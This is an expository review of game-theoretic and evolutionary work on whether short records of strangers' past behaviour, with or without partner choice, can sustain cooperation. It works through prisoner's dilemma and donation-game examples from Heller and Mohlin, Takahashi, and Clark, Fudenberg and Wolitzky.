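# Partner choice and short histories: can a few rounds of past behaviour sustain cooperation?

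## What a short history is and how it can deter defection

People who trade, lend or work with strangers usually know little about them and often never meet them again, so they can't repay good or bad treatment. The prospect that someone will later learn how a stranger behaved can still keep that stranger honest. Economists call this community enforcement. Biologists, who study it as a way cooperation could have evolved, call it indirect reciprocity. Often people learn only the last few things a person did. They often also have partner choice, meaning they can pick whom to deal with, turn a candidate down or leave. Economists, biologists and psychologists have asked whether a few rounds of past behaviour are enough to sustain cooperation, and how much partner choice contributes.

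Suppose a cloth merchant, Alice, has an offer from Bob, a man she has never met. She knows only how he behaved in his last three dealings. He delivered what he had promised in the two most recent, but in the one before them he took the payment and sent spoiled goods. Alice must decide whether to deal with him and, if so, whether to deal honestly. The economists Heller and Mohlin (2018) start from nearly this situation in *Observations on Cooperation*. In their version, Alice is unlikely to meet Bob again, so she can hardly retaliate, and contracts and courts are too incomplete or too costly to help much. Her future partners may also learn how she treated Bob, and much of the difficulty comes from this.

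*Lecture 16*, a graduate lecture on community enforcement (Pei, 2023), gives several reasons why someone like Alice might know so little. People forget the distant past. They meet new partners, as medieval long-distance traders did and users of dating apps do now. Sometimes they do not know who the other party is, as in the refereeing of journal articles.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

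Theorists usually reduce a dealing of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate (deal honestly) or to defect (cheat). With the payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, two numbers describe the whole game:

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −l |
| You defect | 1 + g | 0 |

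Both g and l are positive. You gain g by defecting on somebody who cooperates. You lose l by cooperating with somebody who defects, so l is also what you gain by defecting on a defector. Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Heller and Mohlin, like most theorists, also require that g be less than l + 1, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the largest total payoff.

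In the simpler donation game, a player may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If both give, each ends up with b − c; a player who only receives gets b, and one who only gives loses c. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, fit the game to the table by dividing every payoff by b − c, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l both equal c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, both are one half. They are equal because refusing to give saves c whatever the partner does. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the temptation to defect depends on whether the partner cooperates or defects, and Clark and colleagues regard the donation game as a knife-edge case that hides this difference.

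Many experiments use a one-sided donation game, in which one player is the donor and the other can only receive, with the roles changing from round to round. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, used this form to rule out direct returns. Their participants never met the same person twice, so anyone who gave could be rewarded only by third parties.

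Under direct reciprocity, a player treats a partner according to how that partner treated him, and his own memory can be enough for this. Under indirect reciprocity, he treats a partner according to how that partner treated others. This requires some way for strangers to learn about each other, which a short history can provide.

Settings also differ in what the viewer of a history can do with it. In most theory and many experiments, chance or the experimenter assigns partners, and people decide only how to treat them. Partner choice also lets people pick, refuse or leave a partner. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, points out that earlier models of indirect reciprocity had all assigned the recipient. Alice can decide both whether to deal with Bob and how to treat him. She can send him away, or she can accept his offer and cheat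 him before he cheats her, and these two responses affect her own reputation very differently.

### What goes into a record

A record is whatever a player sees about the past of a partner or potential partner. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) defines the term about as broadly, as signals about a player's past actions and possibly those of his previous partners. In its model, the players themselves decide which signals to disclose, and whoever produces a record may have reasons to leave things out.

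The history window, m, is the number of a player's most recent actions that others see. Alice sees three of Bob's, so m = 3; if m were 0, she would see none. Each action drops out of view after m more, so after one more honest dealing Bob's spoiled goods will no longer be visible, and the next merchant will see three good dealings in a row. Heller and Mohlin instead let each player observe k actions drawn at random from the partner's entire past, reasoning that gossip may come from any point in it. Suppose Bob has dealt a hundred times and cheated once, four dealings ago. A window of three would show only honest dealings. A random sample of three would include the cheating only 3% of the time, but could still include it years later. Other models use a running count of defections over a player's whole life, as Clark and colleagues do in the 2020 paper.

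A short history is defined by what it records as well as by its length. First-order information covers only a player's own past actions. Second-order information also includes how the other party in each encounter behaved, either in that encounter or earlier, and studies differ on which. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record second-order when it depends on both a player's actions and his partners' actions towards him in the same encounters. In Bolton and colleagues' study, recipients cannot act, so the donor instead learns about the earlier behaviour of the last person the recipient had a chance to help. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026), the second-order information is the other party's reputation, good or bad.

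Everyday inquiries are mostly first-order. Someone considering a business partner will call that person's former partners to ask how he behaved, but will seldom ask how the former partners themselves behaved. Online markets are harder to classify. The 2021 paper counts eBay as first-order and Airbnb as second-order, because Airbnb users can look up the feedback that a person's partners left about their other partners. A year earlier, the same three economists had counted both as first-order. Either classification of Airbnb is defensible, because a user who reads only the summary score has first-order information, while one who also looks up the reviewers has more.

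### When one defection does not pay

To see how so little information could deter anybody, suppose that people play the two-sided donation game with a new partner each time. Everyone refuses a partner who defected in any of his last m actions and gives to anyone else. Bob has a clean record and is thinking of refusing once and then going back to giving.

Today he saves c. At his next encounter the partner sees the defection and withholds b. The same happens at the encounter after that, and so on until m further actions have pushed the defection out of the window. A loss that comes later counts for less. Write d for the weight Bob puts on the next encounter relative to the present one; d is below 1 because he is impatient, or because there may be no next encounter, or both. The loss of b at the next encounter then counts as bd, the one after as bd², and the single lapse does not pay when

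c ≤ b(d + d² + … + dᵐ).

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.3, the right-hand side for m = 1 is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. This is less than the 1 that Bob saves, so he gains by lapsing. For m = 2 it is 3 × (0.3 + 0.09) = 1.17, and he loses by lapsing. It rises only to about 1.25 for m = 3, and to about 1.29 with an unlimited record, because each extra entry extends the punishment to a more distant encounter, which matters less. The 3-to-1 ratio of b to c is common. Tateishi and Imada, for example, described to their participants a game in which money tripled on its way to the recipient and donors saw the recipient's last five rounds as a donor.

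At d = 0.3, a window of three does not keep Bob honest. The sum compares honesty with only one plan, in which Bob defects once and then gives to m partners in a row who give him nothing. He does better by defecting every time, which brings him 3 now and 0 ever after, while permanent honesty brings 2 per encounter, worth 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.86. No value of m changes this, because the visible history of someone who defects every time always contains a defection.

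The general condition for honesty to beat permanent defection is b ≤ (b − c)/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ c/b, or one third in the example. A window of one action deters a single lapse under the same condition. A longer window therefore adds no deterrence under this rule, since one action is already enough when d is above one third and no history is enough when d is below it. A longer window does make it harder to return to cooperation. To regain a clean record, an offender must make m gifts for which he receives nothing, and this is worthwhile only if dᵐ is at least c/b. For m = 3, that means d must be about 0.69 or more. A moderately patient player, with d at one half, would never choose to cheat under a three-action window, but if he defected once by accident he would have no reason to reform.

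Length matters in earnest when the offender need not pay his way back. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of graduate lecture slides, works through a repeated game between two fixed players in which a defection sets off k rounds of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. His payoffs are those of b = 3 and c = 1 with 1 added throughout. During the punishment the offender loses b but also saves c, so that each punished round costs him only b − c, and the condition becomes

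c ≤ (b − c)(d + d² + … + dᵏ).

One round of punishment now deters defection only if d is at least one half. As k grows, this threshold falls towards one third. At d = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.8 with a history of one round, which is too low to deter defection, and about 1.25 with a history of three, which is enough. Defecting again each time the punishment ends does not help the offender, because the same calculation applies to each defection.

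That result needs extra conditions to apply to strangers, because Osborne's players remember why they are defecting on each other. If strangers see only Bob's last three actions, then each time he defects on someone who is punishing him, he adds a new defection to the window, and the punishment never ends. If everyone instead refuses to deal with him, he takes no new actions, and the old defection stays in the window. For the punishment to end after m encounters, either the defection must expire by date, or the record must show that Bob's later defections were against people who were defecting on him. How much a longer window deters defection therefore depends on what the entries contain and what viewers can do.

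### Who will do the punishing?

We have assumed so far that the people Bob meets will punish him. Early in his slides, Osborne asks whether it is optimal for each player to carry out the punishment. Among strangers whose records show only past actions, it often isn't.

An example with three people shows why. Suppose the window is one action, with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5, values at which the threat should easily deter Bob. Bob nevertheless cheated in his last encounter, and he now meets Alice, whose record is clean. Under the rule, she should defect on him, which saves her 1. Her next partner, Carol, sees that Alice's last action was a defection but not whom it was against, so Carol follows the same rule and defects on Alice. Alice therefore loses 3 one encounter later, which is worth 1.5 to her today, more than the 1 she saved. She does better to give to Bob and keep her record clean. Bob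 can work this out too, so the threat no longer deters him.

Whatever the numbers, any expected punishment strong enough to make Bob's defection unprofitable also makes Alice's unprofitable, because both face the same inequality, with the same c saved and the same b lost. A longer window only increases what Alice loses by punishing, from 2.25 at m = 2 to 2.63 at m = 3. Clark and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that players penalised for defecting on cooperators "must be equally penalized for defecting against opponents who defect".

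This punisher's problem is more often called the scoring dilemma, as in Okada's *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (2020). The name comes from image scoring, the rule of helping those who helped others, as judged by first-order information alone. Roberts calls the dilemma the rule's Achilles heel and adds that if Alice does help Bob, she weakens the discrimination on which cooperation depends. The problem also follows from the payoffs in the donation game, where a gift costs Alice c and improves her record by the same amount whoever receives it. She therefore has a reason to give to everybody or to nobody. As Clark and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper, she will discriminate between good and bad recipients only if she is exactly indifferent between giving and not giving, and such indifference is a weak basis for a social practice.

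If people follow the rule anyway, out of habit or indignation, a longer memory can make mistakes more damaging. Suppose Bob defects by mistake. Each of the next m people he meets defects on him, and because the rule considers only actions, each of them is then punished by m further people. With a window of one, the mark passes from person to person without multiplying, but with a window of three, one mistake marks three people, then nine, then twenty-seven, at least while the population is large enough that they seldom meet each other.

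In the donation game, Alice saves the same c whether she refuses Bob or an honest man. In a prisoner's dilemma with l greater than g, she gains more by defecting on a likely cheat than on a likely cooperator. That difference could be enough to make her punish the cheat and spare the cooperator, even if defecting hurts her record equally in both cases. Much of the equilibrium theory here depends on this difference in gains.

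The more obvious remedy is to let Carol see more. If she knew that Alice had defected against a man who had himself defected, she could excuse it. Bolton and colleagues explain that this second-order information lets her tell whether someone who refused to help "justifiably punished a keeper" or "exploited a giver". The standing rule builds on this distinction. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help somebody in good standing, so refusing to help a bad player does not count against the refuser. Alice can then refuse Bob, save her 1 and keep her good standing with Carol.

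The remedy is good on paper, but it demands a lot of Carol. She may not be able to find Bob's cheating by looking him up, because it may have left the window by the time she meets Alice. Alice's record therefore has to include the context for her refusal. Carol and Alice must also agree about Bob. If Carol thinks well of him, she takes Alice's refusal for meanness and marks her down, which Okada calls the "dilemma of punishment". It is also unclear whether Carol has any reason to treat justified punishers better than unjustified ones. Bolton and colleagues argue that a second layer of information only moves the incentive to shirk one step further away, where players may or may not think to look for it.

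Alice might also avoid this difficulty by choosing an honest partner instead of Bob. She could then withhold her help from him without a defection entering her record. Roberts hypothesizes that one other cooperator in the group is enough for this. But people can be tempted to end such an exclusion early. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, study records that expire after a finite time, and note that it is profitable to trust a defaulter whose bad entry is about to lapse.

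So we need evidence on how many past rounds a record must cover before it changes behaviour, what each entry must contain, and how the person who reads it must be able to respond. The clearest studies vary one of these and hold the others constant. Bolton and colleagues assigned partners and showed donors at most the recipient's latest action, varying whether donors also learned the context of that action. In his main simulations, Roberts kept the entry to a single first-order action and varied whether donors could choose their partners. When a study both lengthens the record and lets people refuse partners, either change could explain a rise in cooperation.

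## Equilibrium theory: what a stranger's past actions can support when partners are assigned

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Cooperation among strangers can be an equilibrium only if Bob does at least as well by dealing honestly as by cheating, and Alice does at least as well by punishing a cheat as by letting him off. When partners are assigned at random, Alice's condition is harder to meet, because punishing Bob can spoil her own record. Economists have found several ways to meet it, most of which depend on how g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, compares with l, the gain from defecting on a defector.

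Either g or l can be larger. In an example from Clark and colleagues' 2020 paper, an animal that joins others in mobbing a predator always takes a risk, but a much smaller one if the others join in too. Hanging back is therefore most tempting when the others hang back, which makes l larger than g. In their 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues add that l is also larger than g for firms that choose between a high and a low price, but typically smaller for firms that choose how much to produce.

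### Cooperation without any record

In a small group, people can keep cooperating without any records through what economists call contagion (Kandori 1992; Ellison 1994). Everyone begins by cooperating, and anyone who suffers a defection defects on all later partners. If Bob cheats Alice, she cheats the next person she meets, that person does the same, and the defection spreads until it comes back to Bob.

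The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so a defection needs at least ten rounds to reach everybody in a town of a thousand people, and twenty in a city of a million. In the early rounds, Bob will rarely meet anyone whom his cheating has affected. However patient he is, the threat of eventual collapse will not deter him if the population is large enough.

Ellison pointed out that contagion also breaks down if even one person always defects. Heller and Mohlin explain that the others will then believe a contagion has probably started somewhere, even if nobody has cheated them for a long time, and so they have little left to protect by cooperating. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves more generally that cooperation is impossible in large anonymous groups if some players may be of a type that never cooperates and the number of such players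 varies smoothly enough. Letting people recognise each other helps little when the group is large relative to their patience. Large populations therefore need some way to pass on information about what people did to others.

### Players who are indifferent

Suppose Alice has first-order information about Bob's whole past. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) showed that this can be enough to sustain cooperation in a large community. In the paper's equilibrium, every player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Alice therefore gains nothing by either punishing Bob or sparing him, so she is willing to follow the rule that specifies when to do each.

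The donation game is the simplest case. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5, and players see only a partner's last action (m = 1). Everyone gives to a partner who gave last time, and gives with probability one third to a partner who refused. If Alice gives, she loses 1 now but raises the chance that her next partner gives to her from one third to one. That increase is worth two thirds of 3, or 2, at the next encounter, which is worth 1 today. Her loss and gain are equal whoever her partner is, so she is willing to give to Carol, who gave last time, and usually to refuse Bob, who didn't. If everyone starts out giving, everyone goes on giving.

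Other prisoner's dilemmas need a more elaborate rule, which Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, a set of slides on Takahashi's paper, sets out. Each record carries a target payoff V between 0 and 1, and a partner who sees the record cooperates with probability V. After each encounter the target moves by just enough to cancel whatever the player gained by defecting. If p is the probability that today's partner cooperates, the gap between tomorrow's target after cooperation and tomorrow's target after defection has to be

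((1 − d)/d) × (pg + (1 − p)l).

The rule works for any g and l if d is at least both g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l).

In the donation game g equals l, so the gap does not depend on p, and a record of one action is enough to provide the incentive. In any other prisoner's dilemma, the right penalty for Alice's latest defection depends on p, which depends on her record before that encounter. Her next partner must therefore also know her previous action, and to interpret that he must know the one before it, and so on back through her record. Celiktemur reports the corresponding result that, unless g equals l, no equilibrium of this kind exists with records of bounded length.

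Takahashi found that his equilibrium tolerates some noise, both in people's actions and in the records of them, and that it also works in finite populations. After a larger shock, in which many people defect by mistake for a while and then resume following the rule, cooperation returns to its old level if g is less than l, dies out if g is greater than l, and stays at its reduced level if the two are equal.

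A more serious weakness is that players gain nothing from the information they are supposed to act on. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya 2014) showed that the result fails if looking at a partner's past has any cost, however small. Alice does equally well whether she gives to Bob or refuses him, so she will not pay even a hundredth of a cent to learn which he deserves. Players then have no reason to keep a good record, because nobody will look at it. Shortening the record does not help as long as reading it still has some cost. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players exchange costless messages, with an equilibrium that survives a very small cost of looking.

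### Grim trigger with only the last action

Takahashi also asked what happens if players must strictly prefer to follow the rule. He used a form of grim trigger, in which two players cooperate if both have clean records and otherwise both defect.

When Alice meets Carol and both have clean records, cooperating from now on is worth 1/(1 − d) to Alice. Defecting brings her 1 + g today and nothing afterwards, so she cooperates if d is greater than g/(1 + g). When she meets Bob, whose record is bad, she knows he will defect. If she defects too, she gets 0 today and, because her record is now bad, 0 from then on. If she cooperates, she loses l today but keeps a clean record worth d/(1 − d). She therefore punishes him only if l is greater than d/(1 − d), which means d must be less than l/(1 + l).

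Alice must therefore be patient enough to stay honest, but not so patient that she protects her record no matter how much she loses by doing so. A suitable d exists only if g is less than l. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the lower and upper limits on d are both one third, so no value of d works.

A window of one is enough for this rule. Under it, anyone who has defected once keeps defecting, so the last action adequately summarises everything before it. With g = 1.5 and l = 1.8, for example, the rule works for d between 0.6 and about 0.64.

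More patient players need a longer window because they value their own records too much to punish anyone. Takahashi solves this with a method from Ellison, in which players look only at the action their partner took T encounters ago. This splits their dealings into T separate games played in turn. Successive encounters in the same game are T encounters apart, so the weight on the next one is dᵀ instead of d. The longer window therefore delays the punishment rather than making it heavier. With d = 0.95 and T = 9, the weight is about 0.63, which is inside the range. Players then need to see nine past actions, although they ignore the eight most recent.

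All of this assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Under grim trigger, a person who meets a defector defects from then on, so a single mistaken defection eventually leads everyone to defect.

### A few people who never adapt

In any large population, some people will behave in a fixed way even when it lowers their payoff. Heller and Mohlin add a small fraction of such committed players to the model and ask which equilibria remain as that fraction shrinks towards zero. Players meet random partners in a very large population, and each privately sees a random sample of k actions from the partner's past, so the information is again first-order. Players care only about their long-run average payoff, so future encounters count as much as present ones. A player's choice may depend on what he sees of the partner, but not on the date or his own past.

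Even a few committed players make records informative. If some people defect more often than others, a partner whose sample contains defections is more likely to defect now. The gain from defecting is therefore closer to l against such a partner and closer to g against one with a clean sample. Unless g equals l, Alice can't be indifferent in both cases, and Takahashi's equilibrium no longer holds.

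If g is greater than l, defecting helps a player most against partners who are likely to cooperate, so anyone who defects only some of the time will do so against partners with good records. People with bad records therefore meet at least as much cooperation as people with good ones. This means that someone who always defects meets at least as much cooperation as anyone else, and also gains from defecting in every encounter. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium in this case, however large k is, as long as the committed players do not all behave exactly like everyone else.

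If g is less than l, two observed actions are enough for full cooperation. Ordinary players cooperate when the sample contains no defections and defect when it contains two or more. When it contains exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

This mixed response to a single defection is unavoidable. If nobody punished a single defection, Alice could defect very occasionally at almost no risk, since a small sample would rarely contain two of her defections. If everybody punished it, defection would spread. With k = 2, each defection would appear in the samples of two later partners on average. Both would defect, and each of their defections would appear in two more samples.

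Heller and Mohlin work out an example with k = 2, g = 1 and l = 3, in which the committed players simply toss a coin each time. In equilibrium, one sixth of ordinary players punish a single defection. If Alice defects today, on average two later partners will see it, one in six of them will punish her, and each punishment costs her 4, because she gets −3 instead of 1. Her expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × 4, or about 1.33. What she gains depends on the sample in front of her:

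| Defections in Bob's sample | Chance that Bob defects now | Alice's gain from defecting today | Her expected later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| One | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Two | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 |

If she defects, her later loss is the same in every row, because her record will not show whom she defected on. Her immediate gain from defecting is larger the more she suspects that Bob will defect, because l is greater than g. She therefore cooperates if she sees no defections in her partner's record, defects if she sees more than one, and is indifferent only if she sees exactly one.

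The proportion of punishers also corrects itself. If fewer than one sixth of ordinary players punish a single defection, those who do earn more than those who don't, and imitation would increase their number until there were too many and they earned less. When players observe two or more of a partner's past actions, some version of this equilibrium exists whatever fixed behaviour the committed players follow.

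The donation game, where g equals l, lies on the boundary, so Alice gains the same amount from refusing whatever she sees. The mixed response and many other rules still support cooperation, but none of them is evolutionarily stable. A rule is evolutionarily stable if any small group who switch together to another rule do worse than everyone else, and only universal defection meets this condition. Many experiments on reputation use the donation game, and this theory predicts that cooperation in them is possible but fragile.

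### Two recent actions in place of two random ones

A history window shows a partner's recent actions rather than a random sample from a whole life. The difference could matter because a window lets Alice time her behaviour, for instance by cheating just after an old defection has dropped out of view. Heller and Mohlin therefore rebuild the model in an appendix using the partner's k most recent actions. In this version, the community has a starting date, players discount the future, and they may take their own past into account.

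If g is greater than l, full cooperation still fails for every k, but partial cooperation may be possible. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that it could survive if people became more willing to cooperate after recently defecting themselves. If g is at most l, two recent actions support full cooperation, provided d is greater than l/(1 + l). In the donation game this threshold equals c/b, or one third with b = 3 and c = 1. Players needed the same patience to stay honest under the simple rule of refusing anyone with a visible defection.

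Takahashi's grim trigger requires patience to be at most l/(1 + l), whereas the mixed response requires it to be at least that high. A patient Alice won't punish under grim trigger because a single defection brings permanent retaliation. Under the mixed response, a defection brings only a limited chance of retaliation, so she is willing to punish even when she is patient.

### When more information does harm

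The case g = 1.5 and l = 1.8 shows how much depends on what a record contains. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2.5, and the cooperator gets −1.8.

Observing one past action (k = 1) is not enough here. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation is then possible only if g is less than 1, and only with some kinds of committed player. Anyone who observes a player who always defects sees one defection, but cooperation can last only if some ordinary players, not all, punish a single defection. By their equations, that share is between 54% and 58% in this case. The permanent defector therefore meets cooperation at least 42% of the time and earns 2.5 each time, so he averages at least about 1.05, while honest players earn 1.

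Observing two actions solves the problem, because everyone who looks at the permanent defector now sees two defections and defects on him. If the committed players toss coins, as in the earlier example, about 27% of ordinary players must punish a single defection. Alice then gains 1.5 from defecting if she sees no defections in her partner's sample, about 1.53 if she sees one and 1.65 if she sees two, while her expected later loss is about 1.53. Because these values are so close, a small misjudgment of the odds could lead her to cheat an honest partner.

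Now suppose the sample shows both sides' actions in each encounter, so Alice can tell whether Bob defected on a cooperator or on another defector. Even with this second-order information, cooperation fails whenever g is greater than (l + 1)/2, which is 1.4 in this case.

Bob gains 1.5 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2.8 each time a later partner defects on him while he cooperates. To deter him, his defection must therefore provoke at least 1.5/2.8, or about 0.54, retaliations on average. Samples are private, so Bob usually doesn't know that he is about to be punished, and he cooperates. The person who punishes him then looks like someone who cheated a cooperator, so she provokes another 0.54 retaliations, and so on. Each defection on a cooperator by a committed player thus leads to about 1.15 more by ordinary players.

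Most people whose records show that they defected on a cooperator are therefore ordinary players who were punishing somebody, whereas mutual defections usually involve at least one committed player. Alice thus has more to fear from a partner whose record shows a mutual defection, and she will certainly defect on him. As a result, defecting on a defector damages a record more than defecting on a cooperator does, so nobody has a reason to reserve defection for those who deserve it.

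A vaguer record fails at the same point. Suppose viewers learn only whether both parties cooperated or there was a conflict, as when two traders blame each other and nobody can check. Every conflict marks both parties, so if each mark leads to at least 0.54 defections, each defection leads to at least 1.07 new ones, and conflict spreads through the population.

Second-order information helps in some games, but neither kind of record is better in every game. With g = 0.5 and l = 0.3, first-order information can't support full cooperation because g is greater than l. Second-order information, which shows both sides' actions, can support it because g is less than 0.65.

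Heller and Mohlin find that the best record shows what Bob did when his partner cooperated, but when his partner defected, it shows only the partner's defection and hides Bob's action. Alice can then defect against a suspected cheat without harming her record if he does defect. Two such observations support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including this one. The result depends on how the committed players behave. If they defect nearly all the time, ordinary people keep appearing in encounters with one defection, either because they punished a committed player or because one defected against them, and such encounters no longer help observers identify likely defectors.

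### Lifetime records, newcomers and errors

Clark and colleagues instead study two models in which people leave the population at random, newcomers with blank records replace them, and records are sometimes wrong. They also require that everyone strictly prefer what the equilibrium prescribes, which rules out Takahashi's indifferent players and Heller and Mohlin's mixed response.

With first-order records, this requirement rules out cooperation whenever g is at least l. Clark and colleagues (2021) prove this by considering a meeting between two people with identical records, who must act alike and so either both cooperate or both defect. If they both cooperate, each prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Defecting on a defector gains no more than defecting on a cooperator and does the same harm to the record, so each also prefers to cooperate with defectors. By the same reasoning, if they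 both defect, each prefers to defect on everybody. Every player thus treats all partners alike, and nobody's record affects how others treat him. Cooperating then brings no better treatment later, so everyone defects. This result covers the donation game.

When g is less than l, a more forgiving kind of grim trigger can work. The 2020 paper calls it a tolerant trigger strategy. Each person's record counts his defections over his whole life. Two people cooperate if both counts are below some threshold K, and otherwise both defect. Anyone who reaches K has a bad record permanently.

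Tolerance for defections matters because recording errors accumulate. Clark and colleagues simulate a population in which each person has an 80% chance of surviving to the next round and 2% of cooperative acts are recorded as defections. If one defection ruins a record, only about 25% of people have good records in the long run. If it takes two, the share settles at about 65% or about 99%, depending on where the population starts.

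The population can't contain too many cooperators, however, because someone has to be willing to punish. Suppose that Alice is one defection short of the threshold and meets a partner with a bad record. She can punish him and lose her good record, or cooperate and keep it but lose l. Let s be the share of people with good records. When lives are long and errors rare, her good record is worth s/(1 − s) in future payoffs, because each encounter brings her 1 with probability s and otherwise forces her into the defection that ends her good record. She punishes only if l is greater than that, so s must be less than l/(1 + l). Newcomers, who can defect a few times before losing their good records, cooperate with partners who have good records only if s is greater than g. Cooperation therefore requires g to be less than l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the upper limit on s is about 71%. At that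 limit, about half of all encounters are between two people with good records, and only those encounters are cooperative.

The 2021 paper obtains a much stronger result from first-order records. It uses a version of Ellison's device, so that people judge each other on widely spaced encounters, and it lets the complete sequence of past actions matter. It also assumes that two partners never settle on one self-enforcing outcome when another would be better for both. Under these conditions, almost everyone can cooperate if g is less than l and either g is less than 1 or l is greater than g + g². If neither holds, everyone defects.

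When g is 1 or more, cooperation depends on people who cooperate even with a defector. Clark and colleagues call their records "supercooperator" records. In the equilibrium they construct, people defect for a while when they are new, and then cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. Each person's recorded defections accumulate until one more would ruin him permanently. He then values his record so highly that he will accept the loss l to protect it, and he cooperates with everybody.

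Cheats benefit from such people. But such people also slow the flow into permanent defection, because they no longer defect except by error. With fewer permanent defectors, everyone else has less reason to punish, so their records stay good for longer too. The share of such people must stay below 1/(1 + g), which is 40% when g = 1.5, because otherwise a newcomer would do best to exploit them by defecting all his life.

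The case g = 1.5 and l = 1.8 fails this test, which requires l to be more than 3.75 when g is 1.5. The share of people who cooperate only with cooperators, plus l − g times the share who cooperate with everyone, must be greater than g. Here l − g is 0.3, so the sum is always less than 1.

Second-order records remove the difficulty. Clark and colleagues show that these records can support almost complete cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma when lives are long and errors are rare. Defecting on a cooperator puts a person in bad standing, but mutual defection does not. The record doesn't need to include the partner's record, because people in bad standing always defect, so the partner's action already reveals his standing. In one version, an offender returns to good standing after a fixed number of mutual defections.

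*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) considers a record of joint results instead. If both parties cooperate, the encounter succeeds with probability p; otherwise it fails. Alice sees all of Bob's past successes and failures but not who caused them. The comparison between g and l no longer matters, because if Bob is going to defect, the encounter will fail whatever Alice does, so she has no reason to cooperate with him however small l is.

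The outcome depends on g and on how often honest effort fails through bad luck. The best equilibrium treats a failure as an offence only some of the time, so that most of an honest person's failures don't count against them. If honest effort succeeds eight times in nine and g is 0.4, the best possible average payoff is 0.81, compared with 1 under full cooperation. At that success rate, cooperation is impossible if g is more than 0.5. Without bad luck, the limit on g would be 1.

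### Why the models disagree

These models give different answers for the same game. For g = 1.5 and l = 1.8, the results are as follows:

| Model | What a viewer sees | Main assumptions | Can people cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi, indifferent players | All the partner's past actions | Looking is free | Yes, if d is at least 0.64 |
| Takahashi, grim trigger | The last action, or a longer window for more patient players | No errors or newcomers | Yes, for suitable d |
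| Heller and Mohlin | One random action | A few committed players, no discounting | No |
| Heller and Mohlin | Two random actions | The same | Yes |
| Heller and Mohlin | Both sides' actions in two random encounters | The same | No |
| Heller and Mohlin | Two random encounters, showing only actions towards cooperators | The same | Yes |
| Clark and colleagues, 2020 | Lifetime count of defections | Errors, newcomers, strict preferences, trigger strategies | No |
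| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | All the partner's past actions | Errors, newcomers, strict preferences | No |
| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | Both sides' actions in all past encounters | The same | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Wolitzky | All past joint successes and failures | Bad luck, newcomers | No |

Two actions are enough to support cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model, while a lifetime of actions is too little in Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's, because the models allow different kinds of equilibrium. Heller and Mohlin's solution needs about a quarter of ordinary players to punish a single defection, although they would do equally well by cooperating. Clark and colleagues do not accept equilibria that depend on such indifference. In *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, they also point out that Heller and Mohlin's players live forever and are infinitely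 patient, and that Takahashi's grim trigger excludes errors and newcomers and lets everybody use a common calendar. They note that without errors, grim trigger can support full cooperation for some values of g and l at which their own theorem rules it out.

Requiring strict preferences seems too demanding here. In Takahashi's model, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every decision, which is why the equilibrium fails if checking a partner's record lowers their payoff even slightly. In Heller and Mohlin's model, they are indifferent only when the record shows a single defection. They strictly prefer to cooperate with a partner who has no defections and to defect against one who has two, so they have some use for the record. The share of punishers also returns to its equilibrium value after a disturbance.

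The disagreement about second-order records has a different source, which is whether partners know what the other has seen. In Clark and colleagues' model, two partners see each other's records before they act, so each knows how the other will behave. If Bob is in bad standing, he expects Alice to defect and defects too, and the encounter enters her record as a harmless mutual defection. In Heller and Mohlin's model, Bob doesn't know whether Alice's sample included his lapse. He cooperates while she defects, and her record shows that she defected against a cooperator. Second-order information can therefore excuse a punisher only if the person she punishes expects to be punished. A public window of recent actions meets that condition because both partners know what the other can see, but private gossip does not.

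Universal defection remains an equilibrium in all of these models. Heller and Mohlin argue that letting players exchange messages before each encounter, for a small deduction from their payoffs, would make cooperation the only stable outcome when g is less than l and players see at least two actions. Without such messages, the theory describes how cooperation can last once a community has it. Clark and colleagues suggest that random mutations might carry a population from universal defection to tolerant trigger strategies, but they don't work out how.

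## Evolutionary models of reputation and memory

Evolutionary models can show how a population comes to follow a cooperative rule, as well as whether the rule lasts. Each member of a simulated population has a fixed strategy, such as always defecting or helping only members with a good reputation. The members play many rounds, and the strategies that earn the most spread because their users have more offspring or other members copy them. The members don't have to reason ahead or judge whether a threat is credible.

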